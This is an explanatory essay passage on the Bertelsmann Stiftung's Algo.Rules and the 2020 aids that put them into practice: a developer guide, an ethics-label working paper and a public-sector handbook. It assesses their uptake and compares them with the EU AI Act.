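The drafters blamed poor implementation for the failure of earlier compendia, so they set out to produce practical aids, as they explain on the Algo.Rules website. In April 2020, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *From principles to practice* acknowledged that the foundation still faced the challenge of getting its principles used. That year the project published four aids: a working paper on measuring ethics, a guide for developers, a discussion paper for executives and a handbook for public administrations.

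### Impact relevance

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's developer guide, written by Michael Puntschuh and Lajla Fetic, appeared in June 2020. Under the guide, developers should first assess a system's "impact relevance" ("Wirkungsrelevanz") before turning to the nine rules. The result determines how much protection the system needs, and therefore which rules the team must follow and how thoroughly. The 2019 text offered no method for this assessment. Puntschuh and Fetic took theirs from a risk matrix that the computer scientists Krafft and Zweig had published in 2019.

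The test has two dimensions, possible harm and dependence. To assess harm, developers consider how far the system could affect basic rights, equality and justice, how many people it affects, whether it endangers society as a whole, and how likely the harm is. To assess dependence, they consider whether a human checks the output before it has consequences, whether people can avoid the system without being disadvantaged, and whether anyone can reverse a wrong decision.

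Puntschuh and Fetic contrast automated cooling with software that diagnoses disease in hospitals, but they do not work through either case. Suppose the cooling system serves an office. A fault makes a few hundred people uncomfortable for an afternoon but does not affect their rights. Nobody checks each adjustment, but the staff can open a window or call the caretaker, who can soon correct the temperature. The system rates low on both dimensions.

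Now suppose the hospital software looks for tumours in scans. A patient can die if it misses a tumour, and if it misses more in one group of patients than in another, it also affects equality. How much patients depend on the software varies with the hospital's procedure. A radiologist who reads every scan independently will catch some of the tumours the software misses, but one who opens only the scans it has flagged will not. Few patients could refuse the software without waiting longer or going elsewhere, and those whose tumours it missed cannot recover the months of treatment they lost. This system rates high on harm, and also high on dependence unless the radiologists check it properly.

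The cooling software would rate much higher in a hospital's blood bank, where a fault could spoil supplies before anyone noticed. The guide therefore has developers examine a system's surroundings as well as its code.

These cases are easy because both dimensions support the same rating. The job filter from the earlier example is harder to rate. It may reject thousands of people, but most of them can apply elsewhere, and a recruiter could still overturn a rejection. Puntschuh and Fetic give no scores or thresholds, and no way to weigh many small harms against a few grave ones. Two teams could answer every question honestly and still choose different levels of protection. The team that rates the system would probably also have to do the extra work that more protection requires. The guide recommends involving the people affected and outside experts, especially social scientists, which would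 make it harder to defend a rating chosen for convenience.

### From rules to questions

For each rule, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's guide gives a fuller explanation, a list of success factors and a set of guiding questions. Puntschuh and Fetic deliberately left out a detailed procedure and call the guide an invitation to think and discuss.

Their treatment of rule 7, on manageability, is among the most concrete. The success factors are to give the people in charge enough expertise and resources, to define responsibility clearly even in large teams, to document what people know about controlling the system, and to prepare for a shutdown in advance. The questions then cover what different groups need, how to keep the system adjustable, how to record its modules and every change to them, and how to switch it off. Applied to the hospital, the questions about switching off might produce a plan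 like this:

- **Warning signs:** The hospital stops using the software if a monthly check finds that it has missed more than an agreed share of tumours.
- **Decision:** The head of radiology decides, and a deputy does so at night.
- **Steps:** The IT department disconnects the software from the scanner, and the radiologists return to the old worklist.
- **Replacement:** Two radiologists from a neighbouring hospital help to read the scans.
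- **Risks:** Patients wait longer for results, so the radiologists read urgent cases first.
- **Information:** The hospital tells its doctors at once, and tells patients whose scans need a second reading.

A hospital that had an off switch but nobody to read the scans afterwards would discover this gap while answering the guide's questions. This improves on the 2019 text, which requires control but does not cover what happens once people exercise it. However, the guide sets no minimum standard for answers, so a team that planned to improvise in every case could still complete the checklist.

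Puntschuh and Fetic also advise teams to look for "quick wins" by starting with whichever rule seems easiest to apply. They expect work on one rule to lead naturally to the others, and remind readers to keep all nine in view. Their advice is in some tension with the drafters' insistence that the rules form a unit, since a team with a deadline may well stop after the first.

Rohde had complained that earlier principles gave companies no reason to comply. The guide offers six reasons: damage prevention, more effective systems, continuous improvement, appeal to customers, user trust, and appeal to developers. It gives figures only for the last, citing a 2019 survey by Miller and Coldicutt in which about 60 per cent of AI developers worried that their products might harm people or society, and 78 per cent wanted practical help in thinking about such effects. The survey supports the claim that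 developers would welcome a guide, but Puntschuh and Fetic offer no evidence that customers would pay more for a system that follows the Algo.Rules.

### A proposed ethics label

Hallensleben and colleagues (2020) took a different approach and tried to make ethics measurable. Their 56-page working paper of April 2020 came from the AI Ethics Impact Group, which the Stiftung had set up with VDE, a German standards organisation. Staff from iRights.Lab and other institutions contributed.

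Their model has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. Each level makes the one above it more specific, ending with something that can be checked. Transparency is a value. One criterion for it might be that people know when software has assessed them, and an indicator could be whether the organisation informs them. The observable would be a fact that an inspector can look for, such as a notice in every letter. The Bertelsmann Stiftung says the requirements should cover both the technology and the way an organisation develops and uses it. The working paper describes how the model might work for transparency, accountability and justice.

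The results would appear on a label similar to the EU's energy label for household appliances, with separate grades for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. An employer could compare two systems for filtering job applicants without studying either vendor's documentation. The group selected these six values after analysing more than 100 sets of guidelines. The drafters of the Algo.Rules had avoided naming values for systems to serve, and none of their nine rules mentions the environment.

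A rating that is good enough for a factory may be too low for a hospital, so the group sorted systems into five classes by harm and dependence, the same two dimensions that the developer guide would use two months later. Systems in class 0 need no regulation, and those in classes 1 to 3 must meet requirements set with the four-level model. Nobody should use a system in class 4, because the risk is too great.

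Class 4 comes closer than rule 7 to the ban Rohde had wanted, because it depends on what a system could do to people rather than on whether its owners control it. The invented welfare office's system, which halves the housing allowance of people with low scores, would rate high on both dimensions because claimants need the money and cannot go to another office. It could fall into class 4 even if it were perfectly documented. Puntschuh and Fetic used the two dimensions in the developer guide but left out the classes and therefore the ban.

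The label would still require moral judgement, because someone has to decide which observables count towards justice and how much weight to give each one. Vendors would then have a reason to improve whatever the inspectors measure. The Stiftung acknowledged that the label, the model and the matrix had "yet to be tested in practice".

### Executives and public administrations

According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's developer guide, the paper for executives covers how the responsibilities of organisations that develop systems interlock with those of organisations that use them. The vendor and the employer face this difficulty with the job filter.

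The project's handbook for the public sector, also by Puntschuh and Fetic (Bertelsmann Stiftung, December 2020), describes eleven roles. Decision-makers, planners and coordinators prepare a project. Funding or contracting bodies, developers and technical implementers build the system. Once it is running, the other roles are the offices that deploy it, its users, the people affected, supporting experts and outside evaluators. The handbook divides a project into 22 steps and names the roles that lead or take part in each. For example, planners define the system's goals after consulting bodies such as anti-discrimination offices.

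The handbook also shows how to turn the rules into requirements that an agency can write into tenders, contracts or grant conditions. The agency can set a goal and let the developer choose the method, or it can prescribe the method.

| Rule | Sample goal | Sample instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1, competency | Staff learn how the system works | Hold at least three workshops each for managers, deploying staff and other employees |
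| 7, manageability | People can adjust the system and switch it off | Provide a form for making corrections and a plan for deciding cases without the system |
| 8, monitoring | Developers keep checking the effects | Report every quarter on the effects on deploying staff, users, affected people and society |
| 9, complaints | Users and affected people can complain easily | Have a human being review any result that someone contests |

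Some of these instructions, such as the quarterly reports and the human review, go beyond the 2019 rules. When an agency includes such requirements in its tenders and contracts, they also partly make up for the missing sanctions, because the agency can reject a bid that ignores the tender or refuse to accept software that breaches the contract.

One of the handbook's three cases is the Austrian software for sorting job seekers. It predicted each person's chance of finding work soon using logistic regression, which estimates a probability from weighted characteristics. These included sex, age, citizenship, education, health and care duties. The software then placed people in one of three groups, and those with middling chances were to benefit most from support. It could have affected up to about 1.2 million job seekers a year. The Austrian employment service piloted it from 2017 and its board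 approved it in 2019, but the service halted it in August 2020 after criticism.

Puntschuh and Fetic draw several practical lessons from the case. The tender required disclosure of the calculation method. Every branch office named a contact person to receive special training, and advisers were to be able to correct wrong data during a conversation and have the software recalculate the result. But Puntschuh and Fetic do not explain what the critics objected to, or discuss whether the software should have used a person's sex, citizenship and care duties at all. An official planning a similar system would probably learn more from that dispute than from the training arrangements.

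The other two cases are crime forecasting by the police in North Rhine-Westphalia and a Berlin chatbot that answers questions about public services. The police compared several models and chose a decision tree over a neural network because officers could understand it better. Rule 6 calls for exactly this kind of comparison, but the police made theirs before the rule existed. Work on all three systems began by 2015, so the cases illustrate the handbook's advice but are not evidence that anyone followed the Algo.Rules.

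### Signs of use

Teachers, journalists and policy specialists have taken some notice of the rules. The Viennese schools website lehrerweb.wien offers a worksheet, *Algo.Rules Arbeitsblatt zu „Coded Bias“*, in which pupils read and summarise the nine rules in connection with a documentary about discrimination by AI. The magazine of a German insurer, ERGO (2021), mentioned the rules and the eleven roles and quoted Julia Gundlach of the Bertelsmann Stiftung's project, who wanted organisations to settle responsibilities early. The article did not mean that ERGO had adopted the rules. Futurium, a discussion platform of the European Commission, hosts a copy of the Stiftung's English text. The file name includes "molavi", the surname of one of the developer guide's editors, so the project may well have supplied it.

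No company or public agency appears to have reported building, buying or changing a system because of the Algo.Rules, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the rules' effects. Organisations may have used the guides without announcing it, since the documents are free and require no registration, but the drafters had good reason to publicise any success. In September 2025, the Algo.Rules website still carried a request for readers to suggest applications on which to test the rules.

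Research on other guidelines gives little reason to assume that the Algo.Rules had a large unseen effect. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff compared prominent guidelines and concluded that they rarely change what practitioners do. He relied partly on a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to ethical dilemmas from their field. Telling participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics made no observable difference to their decisions. Hagendorff's sample included the Asilomar and FAT/ML principles that Rohde had studied, but not the Algo.Rules. The experiment also tested a code without checklists or contract terms, so it does not show whether the aids of 2020 could work.

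*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali and colleagues, looked more closely at the obstacles inside technology companies by interviewing people who worked on AI ethics there. Product launches took priority over their concerns, they had trouble expressing ethics in the metrics by which companies set goals, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they needed. A label with ratings might have helped with the metrics, but a list of guiding questions does little to help a developer whose manager is in a hurry to launch.

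In September 2022, the Bertelsmann Stiftung announced that its "Ethics of Algorithms" project had become reframe[Tech], which looks for ways to reduce the risks of algorithms and encourages their use in the public interest. In September 2025, the rules' website still listed plans to show "by August 2020" how the rules could guide public agencies, although the handbook had been out for almost five years. In June 2026, iRights.Lab still had the Stiftung's developer guide among the research reports on its website.

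### Comparison with the EU AI Act

Much of what the Algo.Rules recommend has since entered European law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, and several of these duties resemble the rules.

| Algo.Rules | Closest provision of the Act | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1, competency | AI literacy of staff, in the 2024 wording | AI systems generally |
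| 3, goals and impact | Risk management and technical documentation | High-risk systems |
| 4, security | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | High-risk systems |
| 5, labeling | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Systems that interact directly with people |
| 7, manageability | Human oversight, including the ability to stop the system | High-risk systems |
| 8, monitoring | Monitoring after the system is on the market | High-risk systems |
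| 6 and 9, intelligibility and complaints | A right to an explanation of certain individual decisions | Most high-risk uses, including hiring |

The Act also supplies much of what the rules lack. It divides duties between the provider of a system and the organisation that deploys it, so the vendor and the employer no longer have to agree on the whole division themselves. People can complain to a public authority, and a company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Act prohibits some purposes outright, including certain kinds of social scoring, however well the developers have documented the system.

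In other respects the Algo.Rules go further than the Act. They cover software that only follows rules written by people, which the Act largely leaves out. The simple program that rejects every applicant without a degree would have to meet all nine rules, but it probably does not count as AI under the Act. Rule 6 also requires checking whether a simpler system would do the job, and the Act contains no such general duty.

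These similarities do not show that the Algo.Rules influenced the Act. The Act's preamble refers to the ethics guidelines that the Commission's expert group published in April 2019, a month after the Algo.Rules, but does not mention the German rules. By then, transparency, oversight and accountability appeared in many sets of principles, so lawmakers could have taken them from many other sources.

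The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Until December 2027, documentation, human oversight and monitoring are voluntary under the AI Act for an employer that uses software to filter job applicants, much as they were when the Algo.Rules appeared.
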